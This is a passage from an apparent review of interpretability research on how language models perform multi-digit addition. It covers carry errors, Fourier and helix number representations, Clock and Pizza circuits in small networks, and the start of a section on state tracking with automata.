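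The digits after a mistake don't follow the rule either. A later version of the paper notes that when a model starts the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3, it tends to continue to 391. The rule would give 301, since 6 + 5 produces a carry into the tens. A wrong 4 at the start of the answer to 256 + 142 leads to 400. The researchers suggest that the model keeps the total close to the true answer. That would fit the rough size estimates that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

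Llama-3 gets all five patterns right because it has to produce a three-digit answer as one token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. It did well when the carry into the first token came directly from the next digit, as in 111,721 + 111,435. Its accuracy fell sharply when the carry started one column further back and passed through a column whose digits add up to nine, as in 111,382 + 111,634. So the weakness appears between tokens, though the model can handle a chain of carries within one.

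### Checking the predicted 97.4 percent

Two digits can sum to anything from 0 to 18. Baeumel and colleagues treat the rule as certain to be right for 18 of these 19 sums and right half the time for the other, so it should get the first digit right $(18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4$ percent of the time. They present this as an almost exact match for the accuracy of Gemma and Mistral.

But the 19 possible sums are not equally likely. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, not one in 19, so the rule should be right 95 percent of the time ($0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$). The models' measured first-digit accuracies fall both above and below these two predictions.

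| Model | No worked example in the prompt | One worked example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, first version of the paper | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, later version | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The ones column produces a carry in only 45 of 100 digit pairs, so assuming no carry is slightly better than flipping a coin. A model that always assumed no carry when the tens digits sum to 9 would be right on 55 percent of those problems and 95.5 percent of all problems. No method that ignores the ones column can do better on random problems. Six of the ten figures in the table are above 95.5 percent, and with 5,000 problems per test, chance would rarely move a figure by even one point. The one-digit rule is therefore not the "upper bound" on performance that the published abstract describes.

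The original match with 97.4 percent looks like a coincidence. Ambiguous columns are about twice as common as the calculation assumes, but the models get 71 to 86 percent of them right instead of the assumed half, so the two errors roughly cancel.

### Adding more numbers

With four operands, the ones column can carry 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the tens. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28, so the tens column carries 2 if it receives 0 or 1 from the ones, and 3 if it receives 2 or 3. The ones digits sum to 21, so the ones column carries 2, the tens column carries 3, and the answer is 901. The rule doesn't use the ones digits when it computes the hundreds digit, so it can't determine whether the carry from the tens is 2 or 3.

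The same happens whenever the tens digits sum to 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29. These are nine of the 37 possible sums, so the paper predicts an accuracy of $(28 + 4.5)/37 = 87.8$ percent. Here too, the sums are not equally likely. With random digits, each final digit is equally likely, so a sum ends in 7, 8 or 9 three times in ten. This gives a predicted accuracy of 85 percent. By the same reasoning, the accuracy for $k$ operands, up to ten, is $1 - (k-1)/20$.

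The table compares both predictions with the first version's measurements, which were made without a worked example in the prompt. For 11 operands, the paper prints 54.0 percent, but its formula gives 55.0 percent.

| Operands | Ambiguous column sums | Paper's prediction | With random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 of 19 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
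| 3 | 4 of 28 | 92.9% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 9 of 37 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 25 of 55 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 8 | 49 of 73 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
| 11 | 90 of 100 | 55.0% | 55% | 5.4% | 12.2% |

These figures cover only the first digit. Mistral got the whole answer right for 93 percent of two-operand problems, 42 percent of four-operand problems and almost none with eight or more. With many operands, the models do much worse than the rule predicts. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't explain this gap, and they suspect that such sums are rare in the training data.

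The rule's coin flips also make a one-digit lookahead seem less accurate than it could be. With four random operands, a tens column that sums to 27 reaches 30 only if the ones column carries 3, which happens 2 percent of the time. A sum of 28 needs a carry of at least 2, which happens 40 percent of the time, and a sum of 29 needs at least 1, which happens 93 percent of the time. A model that had learned how large carries usually are could look only at the tens column and still get about 95 percent of hundreds digits right with four operands, and about 94 percent with eight. A one-digit lookahead alone therefore can't explain the decline in the table. The models must also be estimating the carry poorly from the column they do use.

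### Adding longer numbers

With two operands, the difficulty grows with the number of digits because each extra column might sum to 9. The chance that at least one of $m$ columns does is $1 - 0.9^m$, where $m$ excludes the ones column because no carry can come into it.

| Columns that could be ambiguous | At least one sums to 9 | At least one error, if the model guesses each one |
| --- | --- | --- |
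| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |

The last column of the table assumes that the model guesses each ambiguous column by an independent coin flip. A model that got 80 percent of the ambiguous columns right would still get a third of 20-digit sums wrong. Each additional column is another chance for an error, so a method that gets almost all short sums right can fail on most long ones.

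Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models from 2025 to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were "close carry errors", in which a model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers, as if one had shifted sideways.

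If a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability $p$, it correctly solves a problem with $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Bie and colleagues tested this on problems with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. The position of the first error often fitted the formula well, although several models were more reliable at the last close carry.

These results don't test the one-digit rule directly because the totals include the incoming carry. A column whose digits sum to 8 counts as a close carry if a 1 comes in. Such a column never produces a carry, which can be determined from its digits alone, so an error there would have to come from something other than a short lookahead.

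The transformer design allows a longer lookahead. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote new weights directly into two small Qwen2.5 models instead of training them. In all ten sessions, the altered model added perfectly at every length in the final test, although the agent had been able to run it only on numbers of up to 12 digits. A copy of the larger model trained on the same practice material became less accurate as the numbers got longer. The agent's solutions can still fail when five to eight columns in a row all sum to 9, but such runs are very rare.

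### Digit circuits and the carry

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched four models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, for neurons that deal with a single digit position. They grouped problems by the digits in one column, for example putting all problems with 7 + 1 in the ones column together, and selected neurons whose activity distinguished these groups well.

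To check what the neurons do, the researchers copied the activity of the ones-column neurons from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama-3-8B, such swaps produced the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for the ones digit, 33 percent for the tens and 69 percent for the hundreds.

About 60 percent of the neurons in each layer studied belong to at least one of the circuits. Some of these neurons look like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. In a small check, a neuron for even results was in the ones circuit, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. The heuristics may therefore be parts of a more orderly system that works on each digit position separately.

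None of those problems involved a carry. In a further test, the researchers copied the ones circuit's activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into the run on 347 + 231. The model's probability shifted mainly to 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, and much less to 582, which has both. So the carry seems to depend on other components. The test doesn't show how many columns those components use.

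The results for Gemma-2-9B fit the one-digit rule more closely. When computing the hundreds digit, the model has a large circuit for the hundreds column, a tens circuit that mostly disappears after a few layers, and no ones circuit. But the problems used to find these circuits had no carries, so the search would have missed a neuron that responds only when the ones column produces a carry. The model gets 98.8 percent of first digits right, which suggests that it has some signal for carries from the ones column.

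In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used probes to find where different kinds of information appear in the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The form of the expression became readable first, then the carries and the sum, then the separate digits of the answer. The correct answer token usually reached the top rank only in the last few layers. Probes read the carries from the ones, tens and hundreds columns almost perfectly by about layer 19. All three carries became readable at about the same depth, whereas the carry from the ones should appear first if the model worked strictly column by column.

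This doesn't contradict the one-digit rule, since Llama-3 has to produce all three digits of a short answer at once. Yan's probes can't show whether the model uses these carries, but they do show that a model can have carries from several columns available before it writes anything. In a separate causal study, *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that different attention heads handle carries of different lengths, which is hard to reconcile with a strict one-digit limit.

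### Carries as a noisy quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that explains both the errors at nines and the models' partial success there. They studied Qwen3-4B, a model with one token per digit, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, which combines all the columns to the right:

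$$\Phi_i = \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} + \frac{t_{i-2}}{100} + \frac{t_{i-3}}{1000} + \cdots, \qquad c_i = \lfloor \Phi_i \rfloor.$$

Rounding $\Phi_i$ down gives the exact carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, it is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40. For 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which is only just enough for a carry. If the model's estimate contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of an error is

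$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi_i$ and $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Errors should therefore be common when $\Phi_i$ is close to a whole number and rare in between. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-4B, and the curve that fitted it best had $\sigma$ at about 0.05. With that value, the formula gives an error rate of 34 percent for 147 + 255 and practically zero for 147 + 293.

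This makes the lookahead a matter of degree. A change of one in the next column's digit sum moves $\Phi_i$ by 0.1, which is large compared with the noise. A change of one in the column after that moves it by only 0.01, so that column influences the answer but doesn't reliably decide it. For three-digit problems whose tens digits sum to 9, the formula predicts that about 69 percent of answers will be correct when there is a carry from the ones and 76 percent when there isn't. These figures are much closer to the results for Mistral and Gemma than the rule's 50 percent is, although Wen and colleagues fitted the noise to a different model and task.

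The noise also grew with the number of operands, to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even the next column is hard to read precisely, which could explain why the models do worse than the one-digit rule when they add many numbers.

Two experiments support the account. When the researchers pushed the model's final state toward a higher or lower carry, the answer digit changed, and states close to a threshold needed a smaller push. They also recomputed the answer digits from probe estimates of the column sum and the carry. Supplying the true carry raised digit accuracy from 87 to 96 percent, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 91, so the carry is the less reliable of the two. But the study mostly examined the model's last layer, so it doesn't identify which components compute the carry potential or add the noise.

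Wen and colleagues also examined small addition networks from Quirke and colleagues. A partly trained network made errors near the same thresholds, and its internal states for neighboring digits overlapped. In a fully trained network, those states were more clearly separated. The noisy carry may therefore be a stage that a network can get past with enough training on addition.

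## Whether periodic number features amount to an algorithm

Some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, such as "the first number is even", concern remainders or last digits. Other researchers think these rules belong to a single system, in which a network places each number on several circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. This is the strongest case against the heuristic reading, because one short formula would replace hundreds of separate rules.

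### Adding numbers by adding angles

Choose a period $T$ and put each whole number $n$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi n/T$. Its coordinates are then

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

A Fourier feature is an internal representation that places numbers on a circle with some period $T$. Two numbers land on the same point if they leave the same remainder after division by $T$, so the circle with period 10 records a number's last digit and the circle with period 2 records whether it is even.

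Write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the angles of the two numbers to add. Trigonometry gives the coordinates of their sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Each term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A network that can do these four multiplications can find the point for the sum without a table of sums. It can then score each candidate answer, at angle $\gamma$, by

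$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma = \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the candidate leaves the same remainder as the true sum.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, uses the example of 6 + 8, with angles on three circles.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Total | Remainder of the sum |
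| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, the same point as 144° | 4 |

These circles leave 14 tied with 4, 24 and every other number that ends in 4. A circle with period 100 breaks the tie for numbers below 100, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 14 into 13 or 15. Using all four circles solves both problems. The next table shows some candidates' scores when every circle counts equally.

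| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 13 or 15 | -1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 4 or 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 114 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The short periods greatly lower the scores of neighboring numbers. Among numbers below 100, those off by ten now have the next-highest scores, and 114 still ties with 14.

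### The circuit in a small network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that a network can learn this method by itself. They trained small transformers on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder of $a + b$ after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The transformer had a single layer, and the modulus was 113 (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023).

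Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights and activations, then checked it by ablating Fourier components. The network first memorized its training examples, and the circuit for adding angles formed gradually.

The network used several circles, each with its own frequency $k$. Each circle puts the number $n$ at the angle $2\pi k n/113$. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this imprecision as the weakness of a single circle. With $k = 17$, the same wrong answer is 54° from the right one and scores only 0.59. Different frequencies put different numbers next to each other, so only the right answer scores highly on all the circles.

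This is good evidence that a network can learn a compact procedure from examples. But modulus 113 allows only 12,769 problems, all small enough for the network to represent. A network that solves them all has mastered the task, and there are no longer problems on which to test length generalization.

### Clock and Pizza

Networks that do modular addition with circles don't all combine them in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention multiplied coordinates as described above, a method they call the Clock. The other, whose attention they fixed at a constant value, learned a different method, the Pizza.

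The Pizza method also begins by placing $a$ and $b$ on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between them. If $w$ is the angle that each unit adds, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The scores that the two methods give to a candidate $c$ are

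$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the center, and so do 2 and 8. A single circle therefore can't distinguish these pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10.

This weakness let Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. They reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8 percent of problems right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. The Clock network got every problem right with the same number of dimensions.

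The Pizza network partly resembles a heuristic bundle. Each circle is reliable for only some inputs, and the network adds the circles' outputs so that they compensate for each other's errors. But a single formula describes every circle and predicts which problems that circle will get wrong, while a bundle of unrelated rules would need a separate description for each rule.

### One template for many networks

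McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both.

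A network could use one set of neurons for remainders after division by 7 and another for remainders after division by 13. But 59 is prime, so the task can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons respond instead to "approximate cosets", which approximate lists of numbers with the same remainder and contain numbers that lie close together on the neuron's circle. They describe the general algorithm as picking several frequencies, finding the approximate cosets that contain the answer, and choosing the number that fits them all best.

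The experiments testing this used feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers. In the feed-forward networks, replacing every neuron's activity with a fitted combination of sine waves still gave 100 percent accuracy on test problems. Transformers required more complicated waves after the first layer. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, all the designs tended to learn frequencies that give exact lists.

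They also prove that a network needs surprisingly few frequencies. If it chooses $m$ frequencies at random for modulus $n$, the right answer beats every other one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

The highest possible score is $m$. The formula requires six frequencies for modulus 113 and eight for modulus 1,130 to give a 90 percent probability of a lead of at least a tenth of that score. The number of frequencies therefore grows much more slowly than the number of possible answers.

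At this level of description, the algorithm and the bundle are similar. In both, each neuron responds to an imprecise condition and raises the scores of the answers that meet it, as in the toy example that picked out 158. The argument for calling the mechanism an algorithm is that a few frequencies and one formula specify all the conditions, which together cover every problem in the task.

### Approximate size and exact remainder

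In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) also found circles in a language model doing ordinary addition, which has no modulus and so would not seem to need them. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on adding numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7 percent of held-out problems right.

The logit lens showed that the model often had an answer within ten of the right one in layers 20 to 30, before it reached the exact number. For 15 + 93 = 108, some components promoted numbers near 108. Others promoted numbers with the right remainder. An MLP in layer 33, for example, promoted even numbers. The researchers broke these effects down into waves across the possible answers, with long waves promoting a broad range and short waves promoting every second, fifth or tenth number. The five strongest waves for this problem,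 added together, were enough to rank 108 first.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long waves (periods above about ten) or the short ones. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Components filtered | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention and MLPs | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

The MLPs mainly supply the approximate size of the answer, and attention contributes more to computing remainders. Removing long waves from the MLPs produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, while removing short waves from attention produced errors of less than six. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide the computation in much the same way.

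The periodic features came from pretraining on text. A GPT-2-XL trained on addition from random starting weights had no such features. It got 94.4 percent right, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small got only 54 percent right from a random start, but it reached 100 percent with each of five seeds when Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings, the vectors that represent number tokens at the input.

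They also report that 93 percent of GPT-J's mistakes are off by a multiple of ten, which they take as a sign of Fourier features. The score table for 6 + 8 does predict such errors, but a missed carry would also produce them, so this evidence is weak. The filtering results are much stronger, but they apply only to numbers up to 260 because the held-out problems came from the same range as the training problems.

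### The helix and the missing step

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied a model with extra training on arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock method in three models without that training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models correctly answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of problems with numbers from 0 to 99, respectively.

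They proposed that these models represent a number by a combination of its size and its positions on four circles:

$$\mathbf{h}(n) = C\left[n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

Here $C$ is a fitted matrix that maps these nine quantities to the model's internal state. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalized helix.

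To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced its state for that number with the state the formula gives for the right number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real state. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so having nine adjustable quantities doesn't by itself explain the result.

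Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The most important 1 percent of neurons was enough for 80 percent of the prompts. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of their performance.

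In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition," Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they don't know how GPT-J gets from the helices of two numbers to the helix of their sum. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric formulas, but could not isolate that computation. The gap is serious because a table of remainder rules could also take in two points on a circle and return a third. They also suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods, since the helix of the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix preserved less of GPT-J's behavior than a general-purpose summary of its internal state with the same number of dimensions.

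### The same neurons for numbers, days and months

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later converts 14 to February. It doesn't use a circle with period 12 for the addition, although it does represent the months in a circle. It adds hours and days of the week in the same way.

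The researchers located the directions in the model's internal state that hold the sum. Copying the values along these directions from 6 + 8 into a question about months should make the model answer February. Around layer 18, such swaps produced the predicted month, day or hour at least 40 percent of the time. For months, the model gave the predicted answer about as often as it normally answers correctly. Reverse swaps, into addition prompts, produced the expected sum over 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large.

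Only 28 neurons (0.2 percent) in the MLP of layer 18 write strongly to these directions. Ablating them reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while ablating all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. The other layers were still working, so the 28 neurons are the core of one step and not a complete adding circuit.

The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron that responds with period 5 also writes to the period-5 circle. Within each group, the neurons' outputs point in different directions and add up to a vector that points to the right remainder. Two neurons handle parity, and without them the model shifted probability to neighboring answers of the wrong parity.

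Llama's MLP neurons could supply the missing multiplication, since each one multiplies two values it computes from the incoming state. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from the starting point and the other from the number to add, as the trigonometric formulas would require. But in plain addition, all 28 mix both numbers in both values. Feucht and colleagues don't show that the resulting products follow the formulas.

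The researchers also steered the model by setting the angles on the circles to those of a chosen sum, and the answers moved accordingly. The circles came from plain addition, so their effect on months and days is good evidence that the tasks share them. However, the researchers had to make the signal about ten times stronger than normal, which is why Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. At natural strength, other parts of the model may outweigh the circles.

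### Periodic patterns without arithmetic

A periodic pattern in a model's number embeddings is much weaker evidence of an algorithm than these interventions. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes, or unusually strong waves, at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. The same spikes appeared without any model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Round numbers are common in text, which is enough to create a pattern that repeats every ten.

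Fu and colleagues then tested whether simple probes could read a number's remainder from its embedding. For the remainder after division by 10, probes on a transformer's embeddings scored 85 (0 is guessing and 100 is perfect). Probes on an LSTM, an older kind of network, did no better than chance after it was trained on the same text, although its wave at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

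Suppose a model represents a two-digit number as the sum of its digits. The last digit contributes a pattern with period 10, but 14 and 23 both become 5, so the sum doesn't determine the last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that, in general, a probe for this kind of information needs a periodic wave to succeed, but that even a very strong wave doesn't guarantee success.

They criticize earlier work, including Nanda's and Zhou's, for inferring arithmetic structure from the waves alone. The criticism is fair for the parts of that work that rely on spectra. But Nanda and colleagues also ablated the waves, and Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they filtered the waves out. A pattern left over from word counts would not explain that drop.

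### A separate rule or part of a circle

A neuron with period 10 might respond most strongly when the sum ends in 4. The matching program of Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder heuristic, since the tenth of prompts that activate it most would be exactly those whose sum ends in 4. A neuron with a very long period responds most strongly to one range of sums, so the program could label it a result-range heuristic. A heuristic label and a circular code can therefore describe the same neuron, so the success of the labels isn't evidence against a circular code.

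Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as "only a partial view" of arithmetic in language models. They point out that Zhou and colleagues studied addition in models with extra training on arithmetic, while their own heuristics cover four operations in models without it. They think many heuristics use Fourier features as inputs, alongside other kinds of information. Later studies by Kantamneni and Tegmark and by Feucht and colleagues answer the point about extra training, since they also found circles in ordinary pretrained models. The point about the other operations remains unanswered, and the helix's weaker results on division and multiplication support it.

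Researchers can measure how much of the computation is circular by replacing neurons with the formula and checking how much performance remains. All of it remained in the small feed-forward networks of McCracken and colleagues, and about three quarters remained in GPT-J for sums of two-digit numbers. GPT-J's loss may be due to other heuristics in the model or a poor choice of waves in the formula.

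A more decisive experiment would use positions between the whole numbers. On the circle with period 5, each unit corresponds to 72°. An experimenter could rotate the representations of both operands by 36°, keeping their natural strength, and measure the position of the sum on the same circle. If the model adds angles, the sum should move by 72° for every pair of operands. Separate rules for whole remainders would not cover these halfway positions, so they give no reason to expect such a consistent shift. The steering experiment by Feucht and colleagues does not settle whether the model adds angles, because it set the sum directly and used only whole-number targets.

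Even a clear success would apply only to the addition step. A model could add angles on each circle and then use a bundle of learned votes to turn the resulting angles into an answer.

### More tasks does not mean larger numbers

The reuse of 28 neurons for months, days and hours is evidence of generality across tasks. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) gives a similar result for arithmetic problems written in words. When a model did not engage its circuit for numerals on such a problem, it almost always failed, although engaging the circuit did not guarantee success. Neither these results nor the shared neurons that Naganna and colleagues found show that the same parts would work on larger numbers.

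A fixed set of periods can cover only a limited range because the combined pattern eventually repeats. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, so adding 100 to a number doesn't change its position on any of the circles. This matches the errors that were too large by exactly 100, in which Llama answered 114 where the experimenters expected 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds for months and days, since those sums are small. The range depends on the choice of periods as well as their size. Periods of 7, 11 and 13 would distinguish 1,001 numbers.

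The linear part of the helix could in principle distinguish 14 from 114. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found an abrupt break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, and they fitted the line only to numbers below 100.

A designer could cover more digits by adding circles with periods of 1,000, 10,000 and so on. Each new circle would only have to determine one more digit, so it would need no more precision than the others. But the network would have to learn each circle separately, whereas column addition uses the same table for every column. By the definitions used here, addition with a fixed set of circles is an orderly shortcut, much like column addition that stops after three columns.

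Circles could still be part of a general algorithm if the model applied them to one group of digits at a time. The Llama-3 models split long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, and Fu and colleagues note that each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000. They found that training on such multi-token sums reliably produced circular representations, while with single-token sums, whether these appeared depended on the method used to adjust the weights. But a circle discards the number of full turns, which is the carry. On a circle with period 10, 6 + 8 comes to 504°, which is the same position as 144°, so the circle gives the 4 and loses the 1. The model needs another mechanism to pass the carry to the next group of digits, and Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama-3's accuracy fell on six-digit sums that required this step.

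Barman and colleagues probed a Llama-3.2-1B model trained on arithmetic. The probes could read the remainders of the two operands but could hardly read the remainder of the sum. The researchers also obtained better remainder features, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested larger sums in the months task, up to 96. Llama-3.1-8B got every question right when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3 percent right overall. Extra training on sums up to 24 raised this to 71.9 percent, with most of the gain on sums up to 36. Training the model only to place the two inputs more accurately on its circles, without showing it any correct answers, worked just as well, at 73.3 percent.

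However, copying just the sharper circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3 percent, so the training must have changed something else that affects accuracy. It may have improved the conversion from a sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues had found that when the original model got a months question wrong, it had often computed the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. A model can therefore have an orderly method for addition and still fail on larger problems because a later step covers too few cases.

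### Whether everything is a heuristic

One researcher went much further than Nikankin and colleagues, and proposed in an online forum discussion that neural networks consist entirely of heuristics, meaning simple, understandable functions whose outputs feed into other such functions. This would include the Clock circuit, since one could treat each multiplication of coordinates as a small heuristic.

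Critics replied that the proposal can't be tested. With no limit on the number of heuristics or how they combine, one can describe any computation as a bundle of heuristics, including column addition. The proposer largely accepted this, but thought the idea still made a useful prediction, that people would be able to understand a network once they had broken it into heuristics. One critic answered that this doesn't follow, because a computer isn't easy to understand even though each of its logic gates is.

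The narrower definitions used here avoid some of this trouble because they exclude column addition. Tighter limits would also make the forum proposal testable. For example, it could require that people be able to understand each heuristic without looking at more than a few others in the same layer. The neurons with period 5 in Llama-3.1-8B would be a good test case, since their separate contributions give the right remainder only when added together.

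## Shortcuts for tracking a changing state

Addition is hard to do in a fixed number of layers because the carry can change at every column. Other tasks also require keeping track of something that each new input can change, such as the position in a chess game given as a list of moves, or the value of a variable in a computer program. Researchers call this state tracking. The obvious algorithm starts from the initial state and applies the updates one by one.

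The standard mathematical model is a semiautomaton, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after $t$ inputs and $\sigma_t$ is the latest input. The simplest interesting example is parity. The state is 0 or 1, an input of 1 switches it, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 produce the states 1, 1, 0, 1. The state is 1 when the number of ones so far is odd and 0 when it is even.

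The carry in a sum of two numbers is also a two-state semiautomaton. A column whose digits sum to 9 leaves the carry unchanged, and any other column resets it. Finding a carry therefore only requires looking back to the nearest column that doesn't sum to 9. Parity has no such resets, so changing any input, however far back, changes the answer.

In another example, the state is the order of a row of cups and each input is a shuffle. Suppose the cups start as ABC, input $x$ swaps the first two places, and input $y$ swaps the last two. The inputs $x, y, x, y$ give BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB in turn. Three cups have six possible orders and five cups have 120. Mathematicians call the systems of shuffles for three and five cups $S_3$ and $S_5$.

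A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, can apply the updates directly because it keeps one internal state and updates it with the same weights at every input. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps runs through its layers only once. If each layer applied one update, the transformer would need 100 layers for 100 inputs.

### Many updates in a few layers

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that far fewer layers are enough. Parity takes only one layer. An attention head can spread its attention evenly over all the inputs to measure how many are ones, and the MLP can then compute whether that count is odd or even.

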